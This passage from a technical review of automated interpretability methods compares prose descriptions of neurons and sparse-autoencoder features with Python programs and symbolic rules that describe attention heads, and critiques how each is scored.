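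To find failures of the first kind, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for strings on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the description. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes concerned spelling, because it doesn't receive the individual letters in a token, so for descriptions about spelling they used a short pattern-matching program to decide which strings fit. They also removed ambiguous sentences from the test. This favors prose descriptions, because a vague one isn't penalized for the cases it leaves open.

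Even so, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the predicted activations didn't occur and half of the actual ones weren't predicted. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the descriptions contain information about their neurons.

Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original score, so a neuron scoring 0.95 was no better described than one scoring 0.80. But all 300 came from the top of the range, and the original score may still separate good descriptions from terrible ones even if it doesn't rank the good ones.

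One objection to the recall figure is that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, and a description can do that while missing many faint activations. But some of the misses were not faint. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as firing on "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", was about equally active on words for large changes. It fired on "negligible" in a sentence about the pandemic's impact on the economy, and still fired when the researchers changed the word to "drastic". Of 100 descriptions with errors of this kind, at least six involved the opposite of the stated concept.

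Another neuron was labeled "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended not to fire on days without "on" before them. The label left out the preposition, which was part of what the neuron responded to. In most of the cases, though, the neuron fired on a coherent concept unrelated to its label.

Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest. The researchers could check only the descriptions of form with a program. Neurons that respond to spelling may just be simpler, so the difference may not mean that checkable descriptions are more accurate.

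### Why a false description can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between the two sets of results with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that claims it fires on "year 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The five strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the reader predicts their activations correctly. The error shows only if "2001" appears in at least one of the five random excerpts. If a share p of all excerpts cont "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test misses the error 99.5% of the time and gives the description a perfect score.

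The problem comes from the choice of test inputs, since a program that matched both years would have passed the same ten excerpts. But someone could list the program's matches and try "2001" immediately, while for prose a language model first had to work out what the sentence covers, with people checking its answers.

### The causal test

To test whether the network uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest, Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each concept, they found two tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly. One task is to continue "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" with the distance in kilometres, and another is to name a country's capital.

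They then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the number or country, copied the activations of chosen neurons from one prompt into the other, and recorded how often the answer changed to match. They chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's score for the relevant description, or by how closely each neuron's activity followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

Choosing neurons by GPT-4's score worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It did better on numbers, but still far worse than the third method, which chose the neurons whose activity best followed the words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The third method had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, but its success shows that some neurons in the layer mattered and that the descriptions did not identify them.

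No single neuron changed the network's answer on any task, so part of the failure may come from describing neurons individually rather than from the descriptions themselves. "Fires on numbers" can be true of a neuron even though the network spreads information about a number across hundreds of neurons. Combining neurons also improved prediction, but the descriptions contributed little. With a learned weighted sum of 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73 when the neurons had similar descriptions and reached 0.69 when they were chosen at random.

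### Is natural language the right medium?

Huang and colleagues end by asking whether prose is a suitable medium for describing neurons at all. Over 30% of the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons contain the phrase "related to". One example is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Other descriptions commonly name a general concept and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Two people could clear up such an ambiguity by talking, but someone reading the description in a database can't ask the explainer to clarify it.

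Their experiments give less support to their case for using a programming language instead, especially to describe groups of neurons that act together, because they did not write programs for the 300 neurons. Code would have settled the ambiguous cases, but a program for the "days of the week" neuron would still have missed "on Google" if the programmer had never seen that phrase.

### Detection and fuzzing

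Simulation scoring is slow because the reader has to produce a number for every token. Sparse autoencoders made this a practical problem, since one can have over 100,000 features and a researcher may train one for each layer. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that its description should mainly separate text that activates it from text that doesn't.

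The research group EleutherAI developed a method with two main tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, the reader sees the description and several short excerpts, and says which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the reader says whether the feature fires on those tokens. In July 2024, EleutherAI published prices for using GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, as the reader.

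| Test | What the reader answers | Errors that can pass | Price per feature, five excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | an activation for every token | a concept that is too broad | 0.47 cents |
| Detection | which excerpts activate the feature | the wrong token in the right kind of text; a concept that is too broad | 0.0125 cents |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are right | the right token with its context left out | 0.0125 cents |

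Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the description with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, adds about 0.02 cents per feature. The low price lets researchers test descriptions on more text. EleutherAI used 70 excerpts per feature for each test, which costs about 0.18 cents at the prices above (own arithmetic), still less than simulation on five excerpts.

Using detection and fuzzing together helps to locate an error in a description. A description that names the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection can miss the opposite error, because a reader can recognise the right kind of passage without knowing which word in it matters.

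Neither test is good at catching a description that is too broad. EleutherAI's example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. For detection, EleutherAI used 50 excerpts on which the feature fires and 20 random ones. The broad description gets all 50 right, and it almost certainly gets the 20 right as well, since few random excerpts contain "stop" at all. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is therefore close to 1. If half of the 50 have "won't", the narrow description misses 25 of them and scores 0.75. Now suppose that nine out of ten uses of "stop" in ordinary text have neither word before them. The broad description's real precision is then only 0.1, and it still wins easily. (The last two suppositions are invented.)

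EleutherAI acknowledged this weakness and tried a test that exposes it. A language model reads the description and writes ten sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the sentences failed to activate it. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was due to poorly written sentences, but they suggest missing context as one explanation. This test is also incomplete, because a model given "stop after don't" will write ten sentences that all activate the feature, without showing how the feature responds to "stop" after "won't".

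In EleutherAI's fuzzing experiments, readers recognised most correct marks but failed badly at rejecting incorrect ones, even though the incorrect marks were on random tokens. The average score on the two tests had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so a description that does well on one measure may do poorly on the other.

Some features also have a simple effect on the network's output but no simple pattern in the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, and its description scored only 0.6 on detection. For such features they suggest intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, show the text to a reader, and measure how much more probable the reader finds the description than after reading ordinary text from the same model. This tests a different causal claim from the one the ablation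 score tests, because the reader never has to predict the feature's activations.

A high score on these tests doesn't show that a feature matters to anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the usual scores were often similar to those from trained transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so a description of one of its features can be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

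### Looking for counterexamples first

If random text rarely exposes an overly broad description, researchers can look for text that should. In 2023, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, ran them through the network and had GPT-4 revise its description, which raised the scores. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi replaced random test sentences with ones that closely resemble the activating text but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, such a sentence might be "please stop here". These sentences exposed biases in existing methods. They also had the explainer write descriptions in separate components and refine them through a branching tree of revisions, and they report that both changes improved the descriptions.

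*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) searches for counterexamples while writing the description. GPT-5 starts with ten excerpts that strongly activate a feature and proposes several hypotheses about it. For each hypothesis, the system writes a sentence that should activate the feature and runs it through the network to check whether it does. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tests it again with different text. A feature with several unrelated meanings can have several accepted hypotheses.

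They compared SAGE with the description method of Neuronpedia, a public website of neurons and features, using GPT-5 for both. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description, that push the feature above half of its highest activation in the original ten excerpts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on held-out text. The table averages their results over the four layers they tested in each model (own arithmetic).

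| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose by between 29% (from 0.75 to 0.97) and 458% (from 0.12 to 0.67), depending on the layer. Predictive accuracy improved much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71, and in one layer it didn't improve.

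The generative gains probably overstate the improvement. SAGE develops its descriptions by writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, which is nearly the same test as generative accuracy. Generative accuracy also favours narrow descriptions, for the same reason that "stop after don't" does well when a model writes the sentences. The predictive gain is more independent evidence, but it is modest, and each layer's result is based on only ten features.

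Individual examples are better evidence for SAGE. Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation from either, and concluded that the feature fires on the ending of "can't". The description of a second feature was about locks in multithreaded code, but left open whether a lock on a door would count. SAGE tried "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate.

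After this much testing, the prose starts to look like code. SAGE's description of the first feature specifies an apostrophe and a "t" after "can", which is practically a search pattern. For a feature that fires on word pieces ending in "m", SAGE ranked the endings with inequality signs, from "UM" down to "AM" and "IM". But the "can't" description also mentions "moderate activations with occasional spillover", a phrase that would fit almost any stray activation and has no equivalent in a search pattern.

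The same approach can test more ambitious labels. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, examine features that supposedly represent reasoning. They argue mathematically that a sparse autoencoder may tend to capture stable cues that accompany reasoning, such as typical phrases, and miss the more varied process behind them. To test a feature, they insert such cue tokens into other text and check whether the feature fires. They also have a language model search for more counterexamples. To take an invented example, a feature that fires on "let me think" in a cake recipe would fail the test.

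*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes descriptions of features without using examples of text that activates them. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's internal activity and trains the later layers to describe it. The trained model can also describe features it did not see in training. Its descriptions still have to be tested on text, and the difficulties with readers and counterexamples apply to them as much as to GPT-4's.

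### A wrong sentence, a weak reader or a neuron with no short description

A description may score only 0.15 because it is wrong, because the reader applied a good description badly, or because no short sentence can capture what the neuron does. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticises the standard procedure for mixing up the interpretability of the feature with the quality of the description and its evaluation. Researchers can partly separate the causes by changing the description, the reader or the neuron while keeping the other two fixed.

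If a new description of the same component scores higher with the same reader, the old description was worse than it had to be. SAGE's improvement in predictive accuracy suggests that this was true of some of Neuronpedia's descriptions, because the features were the same and GPT-5 wrote both sets of descriptions.

If a different reader scores higher with the same description, the first reader caused the lower score. EleutherAI found that reader size affected both detection and fuzzing scores for identical descriptions, although readers of different sizes tended to rank the descriptions similarly. Larger readers did better at simulation, but even the best in Bills and colleagues' tests did worse than people. In FIND, where the true descriptions were known, readers barely beat guessing on string functions.

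Human readers also introduce error, and they cost much more. For neurons in vision models, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgeted about $2.20 to test one description of one neuron, with three people rating 180 inputs, and still expected an error of 20 to 25% in the resulting correlation. A program avoids this source of error because it needs no reader.

The hardest cause of a neuron's low score to establish is that no short description of it exists. Bills and colleagues came closest with an experiment that kept the same explainer and reader but replaced the single neuron with a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. They had GPT-4 describe the direction and predict its activity, adjusted the weights so that the direction matched the predictions better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.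 GPT-4 could therefore explain and predict components of that layer when a short description fit them, so its weakness alone can't account for the neurons' low scores. The 0.718 isn't a fair sample of what the network contains, though, because the procedure selects for high scores.

Many neurons are hard to describe in a single sentence because they respond to several unrelated things, but a description in several parts may still be usable. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups a neuron's activations by meaning and refines a description of each group. It reports significantly higher correlations than methods that write one description in a single pass. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neurons in vision models as weighted sums of concepts. Replacing the neurons with a reader's predictions from these descriptions gave ablation scores more than three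 times as high as earlier methods did.

A persistently low score means only that nobody has found a good short description, perhaps because the search used the wrong vocabulary. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts for which people have no words. A long enough description can always fit a neuron's activity on a limited set of inputs. Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's descriptions with a lookup table of a neuron's average activation on each token. Such a table is a program, but it would need about 50,000 entries for each neuron, one for every token in GPT-2 XL's vocabulary, and it would give "stop" the same value whether or not "don't" came before it.

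## Python programs that stand in for attention heads

Researchers could test the previous section's sentences about neurons only by giving them to a reader. For attention heads, Hayes and colleagues had a language model write Python programs instead. They ran the programs to see whether they reproduced the heads' behaviour, then used them in the network in place of the heads' calculations. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four language models, and believe they are the first to apply program descriptions to models of this size.

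### From recorded attention to code

Researchers call an attention head's table of weights its attention matrix. Row i shows how token i divides its attention among the tokens, and the weights in each row add up to 1. In three of the four models (GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B), a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while in BERT it can also attend to later ones.

Hayes and colleagues recorded these matrices on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, because plain text makes it easier to isolate what a head does. They kept the strongest 2.5% of the weights and listed them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. In one published prompt, for a head in GPT-2's first layer, the word "everywhere" gives almost all its attention to itself, while the full stop gives 0.968 to itself and 0.022 to an earlier exclamation mark. In the prompt, they suggested patterns to look for,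 such as attention to the previous token or to the main word of a phrase, and asked for a Python function that takes a raw sentence and returns the whole matrix.

The explainer, Claude Sonnet 4, could use standard software for arithmetic and grammar analysis. The researchers ran each candidate program and measured how far its matrices were from the real ones, using a standard distance between probability distributions. A program that crashed got the worst possible score. They showed the explainer where its best candidate had done well and badly, and it wrote one revision. They kept whichever version did better on held-out sentences. The project used fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150, or roughly nine cents per head.

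The simplest program of this kind needs only a few lines. This one (an illustration, not from the study) has every token give all its attention to the first token:

```python
def first_token(sentence):
    tokens = tokenize(sentence)
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[:, 0] = 1
    return tokens, A
```

A Python program that stands in for an attention head takes only the sentence as input, while a real head in a late layer works on internal states that earlier layers computed. The program therefore has to produce the same attention matrix in a different way, unlike a rule that researchers derive from the head's weights.

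### The overlap score

To report how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues use a version of intersection over union (IoU) for weights rather than yes-or-no predictions. For a real matrix A and a predicted matrix Â,

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij),

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens i and j. The score is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they have no weight in common.

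Suppose a token divides its attention among three tokens as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the program predicts (1, 0, 0). The smaller values in each position are 0.7, 0 and 0, which add to 0.7. The larger values are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add to 1.3. The score for this row is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, even though the program put all its weight on the token that receives the most attention.

The same calculation gives a formula for the first-token program. If a head puts a share a of its attention on the first token, the minimums add up to a. Each row of both matrices adds up to 1, so the minimums and maximums together always add up to 2, and the maximums must add up to 2 − a. The program scores

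a / (2 − a).

For a head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token, that is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. A high score can therefore mean either that the explainer found a complicated rule or just that the head nearly always does the same thing.

Many heads in language models put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion weights, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. By the formula above, the first-token program would score at least 0.67 on each of these heads. Hayes and colleagues did not study these three models, but they too found that programs attending mainly to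 the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads.

The baselines don't measure how much of the score comes from attention to the first token. The best programs clearly beat all three baselines in every model: attention to a random token, attention from every token to one random column, and attention spread evenly. A program that always picks the first token would have been a much harder baseline to beat, but the comparison doesn't include one.

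A program can also score highly while missing the one thing that a head does. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the first token by default and fires sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 50 follows an apostrophe and that the head follows this rule exactly. A program that always attends to the first token would be right on 98% of the rows and score 0.98/1.02, or 0.96, without mentioning apostrophes. Programs in FIND that ignored a short overwritten interval passed for a similar reason, since a rare exception barely changes an average over all inputs. The program's error is easy to find once somebody thinks of testing apostrophes.

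### Alignment in the four models

The study contains two different sets of average scores for GPT-2 and TinyLlama. The table shows both, and the scores of the programs the explainer wrote for each head. "Best program" means the program with the highest IoU for that head among all those written for the same model.

| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for the head |
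|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | not run | not run |

Hayes and colleagues don't explain the differences of 0.08 and 0.07 between the main text and the appendix. These gaps are larger than those between one model and the next, so the exact averages deserve little weight. The programs fit BERT worst, with low scores for most of its heads. The researchers say this is because training BERT to fill in missing words using the text on both sides produces more complicated attention.

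In the main text, scores rise with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more heads, so each can specialise in a narrower job that is easier to put into code. The head counts don't support this for the two largest models, since Llama-3B has 32 fewer heads than TinyLlama. Attention sinks are another possible explanation. If larger models have more heads that attend mainly to the first token, as Barbero and colleagues found within one model family, simple programs will fit them better without any new specialisation. A head that gave 88% of its attention to the first token would score 0.79 with the first-token program, the same as Llama-3B's average (own arithmetic).

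The trend itself isn't certain. The appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's matches as high-confidence, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's higher average (0.79, compared with 0.69 for GPT-2). It also describes a narrow set of programs recurring across nearly all of Llama-3B's layers. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are fairly simple and that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.60.

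### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the explainer had written for a different head. The program written for the head itself was best for 6 of 144 heads in GPT-2 and 1 of 704 in TinyLlama. If we picked each head's best program at random from the model's library, with one program per head, we would expect one such match in each model (own arithmetic). By this measure, seeing a TinyLlama head's attention did not visibly help the explainer describe it.

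That comparison slightly understates the explainer's performance. The explainer wrote each program for a single head, so if a few general programs score best on most heads, only a few heads can have their own program as the best one. Many programs may also be near-copies of one another, so that the best program scores barely higher than the next. But TinyLlama's heads averaged 0.28 with their own programs and 0.67 with the best ones, a gap that near-copies can't explain, so the explainer usually missed a much better description that it had written for another head.

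Hayes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. That's plausible, and a general program is useful. But it means that the successful step was the search through the library, rather than the explainer's analysis of each head. The search depends on code, because a computer can run 704 programs on the attention data of 704 heads and compare all 495,616 pairs.

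It also changes what a person can learn by reading a program, because the comments and names in the code were written to describe another head. Suppose an explainer writes a program for a head that links verbs to their subjects. The program sends each verb's attention to its subject and every other token's attention to the first token. Suppose a second head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and none to subjects. If one token in ten is a verb, the program overlaps with this head by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and scores 0.81/1.19, or 0.68. In a library without a plain first-token program, it could easily be the best match for the second head. Anyone who read it would then wrongly conclude that the head tracks the subjects of verbs.

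Code at least makes this mistake easy to test for. If we delete the lines about verbs and subjects and leave only the fallback, in which every token attends to the first one, the score rises from 0.68 to 0.82, so the deleted lines were wrong for this head. Researchers could test every branch of every program in the library this way and keep only the lines that improve the score. Hayes and colleagues don't report doing so, and some of their programs contain invented structure. In one BERT example, the program predicts that tokens attend to themselves, but the real head shows no such pattern.

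### Perplexity with programs in place of heads

For the causal test, Hayes and colleagues replace the heads' attention matrices with the programs' matrices, in descending order of the best program's IoU for each head. They first measure perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

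Replacing 25% of the heads with programs raised perplexity by only 16%. The test text came from TinyStories, as did the examples used to write the programs. A cruder positional pattern did far worse in the same test, raising TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000% when it replaced just 5% of the heads. So the effect on perplexity depends on what replaces the heads, and the programs are much better than an arbitrary pattern.

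The researchers also compared IoU with the damage from each replacement. Across pairs of heads and programs, higher IoU went with less damage, and the rank correlation was stronger than 0.9 in every model. Automatic scores for prose descriptions of neurons have a much worse record. Huang and colleagues found that those scores did little better than chance at picking out neurons that mattered for a task.

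But heads that mostly attend to the first token may be both easy to fit and unimportant, which could explain part of that correlation. Programs for these heads would score high and cause small losses even if they captured nothing of value. To separate this effect from that of program quality, researchers could try many programs in each head and check whether those with higher scores cause smaller losses.

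### Question answering, and heads that nobody needs

Hayes and colleagues then tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations and cause and effect. They found no significant drop in performance in any of the four models with up to 30–40% of the heads replaced. Since the programs were derived from children's stories, this is evidence that they also work on other kinds of text.

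This is weaker evidence that the programs describe the heads correctly, because models can often answer such questions just as well with the heads deleted. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the first token and deleted the highest-ranked ones. The table shows the average score on eight multiple-choice tests and the perplexity on ordinary text, before and after the deletion.

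| Model | Heads deleted | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Hayes and colleagues also used three of these tests, HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy, among their six. On those three, Llama-3.1-8B lost between 1 and 3 percentage points when Sok and colleagues deleted a quarter of its heads. A loss that small would be hard to notice in Hayes and colleagues' results, because they asked 200 questions per test, and at that size the standard error of a score near 0.8 is almost 3 points (own arithmetic). So when programs replace up to about a quarter of the heads, a steady score on these questions doesn't show that the programs are any better than deleting those heads. Hayes and colleagues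 also found that some of their models improved slightly when programs replaced a few heads, and they suggest that the effect may be akin to pruning, which means deleting parts of a network.

Perplexity is more revealing than the average test score. In Llama-3.1-8B, deletion raised perplexity by 167% but lowered the average test score by only 4 points. The study of programs used different models and different text, so its much smaller perplexity increase of 16% can't be fairly compared with the increase from deletion.

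Replacing a head with a program can also work better than deleting the head even when the program explains little. In the three models where tokens can't attend to later tokens, the first token attends only to itself, so its internal state never depends on the rest of the text. A head running the first-token program passes the same information from that token to every later position. If every text begins with the same special marker, that information is also the same for every text, so the program has in effect replaced the head with a constant. Deleting the head removes this constant, which the network may well need because its later layers were trained with it.

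*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced attention matrices in models such as BERT with fixed ones that ignore the input, then measured performance using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal states. Replacing half of the matrices caused no major loss in almost all cases, and some models improved. Replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average. Hayes and colleagues don't report how their programs compare with fixed matrices, which would show how much the programs gain by using the words in a sentence and not just their positions.

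### The wrong programs as a control

Hayes and colleagues also report results with the wrong programs. They had the explainer sort the library into six categories using each program's docstring, a short prose summary of what the code does. They then gave each replaced head a random program from a different category than its best program. The table shows the average accuracy over three random draws with 25% of the heads replaced, next to the score from guessing.

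| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SciQ | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Social IQA | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| COPA | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

TinyLlama and Llama-3B score close to chance on nearly every test. The choice of program matters, since there was no significant loss at the same level with the best programs in place.

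Still, the wrong programs may do their damage by adding something harmful rather than by leaving out something useful. Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B reads its smallest vector from the first token and its largest from the apostrophe, so attending to the first token does almost nothing. If other heads work the same way, a wrong program that moves their attention to punctuation or nouns will add large, unwanted vectors to the network's internal state. The model could then fail badly even if those heads were unnecessary. Deleting the heads avoids this problem, so it is the more informative control for the question-answering results.

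The categories overlapped more than the researchers wanted. Their target was an IoU below 0.4 between the average attention patterns of any two categories, and it was missed in all three models. Hayes and colleagues therefore warn that the wrong-category programs don't come from a cleanly separate class of patterns. This probably matters little for the control, because performance still fell to near-guessing even though some of the "wrong" programs resembled the right ones. It matters more for the study's maps of which kinds of heads appear in which layers, which use the same categories, so two heads with different labels may behave much alike. The overlap is also a small warning about prose, since the explainer drew the categories from the docstrings and not from what the code returned.

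### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention matrix is only half of what a head does. For token i, the head's output is

Σ_j A_ij · W v_j,

where v_j is the internal state of token j and W is a table of learned weights that selects what to copy from it. Hayes and colleagues replace A with the program's prediction and leave W and v_j alone. The network still decides what to copy, and the program decides only where to copy it from.

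Two heads could both attend to the previous token, with one copying which word it is and the other copying whether it has a capital letter. The same program would score 1 on both and pass every replacement test, but its reader could not tell that the heads do different jobs. To describe a whole head in code, an explainer would also have to write a function for the copied content that returns a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For now, these programs are more accurately called descriptions of attention patterns.

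IoU also ignores the content that the head copies. It counts an error of 0.1 the same on every token, although the effect on the network depends on the size of the vector copied from that token. In the apostrophe head, for example, the first-token program is right on the rows that contribute least but wrong on the ones that contribute most.

### What the comments leave out

Hayes and colleagues argue for programs over prose because a program is less ambiguous, can directly replace a component and can be formally verified. But they didn't score prose descriptions of the same heads, so their case rests on what code makes possible rather than on a measured difference. For example, in a model that can't look ahead, the attention matrix for a 1,000-token text has 500,500 entries. A program can fill them in immediately, while a reader working from a prose description would have to estimate each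 one.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from the comments in the programs, since each comment is a prose description of the code beside it. Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, an earlier project page from 2025, published three short examples. (What follows is own reading of the code.)

One comment describes tokens attending only to the next token. In the code, the first token attends to itself and the last one attends to the first. These exceptions are reasonable, because the last token has no next token, but the comment doesn't mention them. Another comment describes even attention to the punctuation still to come in the sentence. It doesn't cover a token with no punctuation after it, and two readers could easily guess differently about that case. In the code, such a token attends almost entirely to itself.

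The remaining example, a program meant to link grammatically related words such as a verb and its object, has an error. It locates the words by counting words, but marks the links in a matrix indexed by token. If the model's vocabulary splits an early word into two tokens, every link after it lands one place too early. A reader can't find this error from the comment, which says that attention follows the sentence's grammar, but anyone who runs the program on a sentence with a long or unusual word can see it. The explainer in the 2026 study had helper functions that match words to tokens.

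Researchers could compare the two forms directly with little new material. They could give a reader each program's docstring without the code, have it fill in the attention matrices for some short held-out sentences, and compute the same IoU. An 11-token sentence like the one about Lily would require 66 numbers, which a current language model could manage. If the docstrings scored nearly as well as the programs, most of the information would be in the prose, and code's main advantage would be that it runs quickly and gives everyone the same answer.

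## Symbolic rules for attention features, and the exceptions that examples hide

Hayes and colleagues' Python programs describe where an attention head attends, but the network's own weights still determine what the head copies. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe both. They write rules for which pairs of words should make a feature fire, calculating them from the weights of GPT-2 Small instead of asking a language model to summarise examples.

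### Two scores and three kinds of rule

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head, with 2,048 output features per head. They used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features to describe each head's input, then asked which input features make a given output feature fire.

At each token, a head compares the current token, called the query, with every token so far, called the keys. Two numbers calculated from the weights describe what happens next. The attention score of a query feature q and a key feature k measures how strongly a token with q draws on a token with k. The value score V(k) measures how much the content copied from a token with k raises or lowers the output feature. The output feature's activation at the current token is

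max(0, Σ_i a_i · Σ_k f_k(i) · V(k)),

where a_i is the share of attention that token i receives and f_k(i) is how active feature k is on it. A token's share of attention grows exponentially with the attention scores of the features on the two tokens, and the shares add up to 1.

A key with a high attention score and a positive value score gives a skip-gram rule, such as "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", where the dots stand for any text in between. If the value score is negative, it gives an absence rule, such as "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English". When a text contains keys of both kinds, they compete for attention, and the outcome can depend on how many there are of each, which makes it a counting rule. In the simplest case, both kinds attract equal attention and have value scores of v and −v. With n keys of the first kind and m of the second, the sum is proportional to v(n − m)/(n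 + m), so the feature fires only if n is greater than m. (This simplified case is this report's own, not the paper's.) The paper has only a few real examples of counting, including a feature that tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times.

The Canadian rules are illustrations. One real rule is "[If] ... [then]", which explains all three strong activations that the paper shows for its feature. Unlike the illustrations, the real rules predict only that an output feature fires. Friedman and colleagues did not work out which words, such as "English", each output feature makes more likely.

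### The URL feature and "twitter"

One feature in the first layer normally fires at the end of web addresses. Its skip-gram rule is "[://] ... [com]". It fires on the "com" of a cnbc.com address but not on the "com" of twitter.com, and the reason is visible in the weights.

| Key | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score of "twitter" is barely below zero, so the word does little harm directly. It mostly works by drawing attention away from "://". Suppose that all three input features are active at a strength of 10 and that no other token attracts attention. (These strengths and the arithmetic are own additions.) Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://" and the feature's activation is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. One "twitter" attracts e^(100 × 0.018), or about 6 times as much attention as "://", which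 leaves "://" with 14%. The activation falls to

10 × (0.142 × 0.119 − 0.858 × 0.007) ≈ 0.11.

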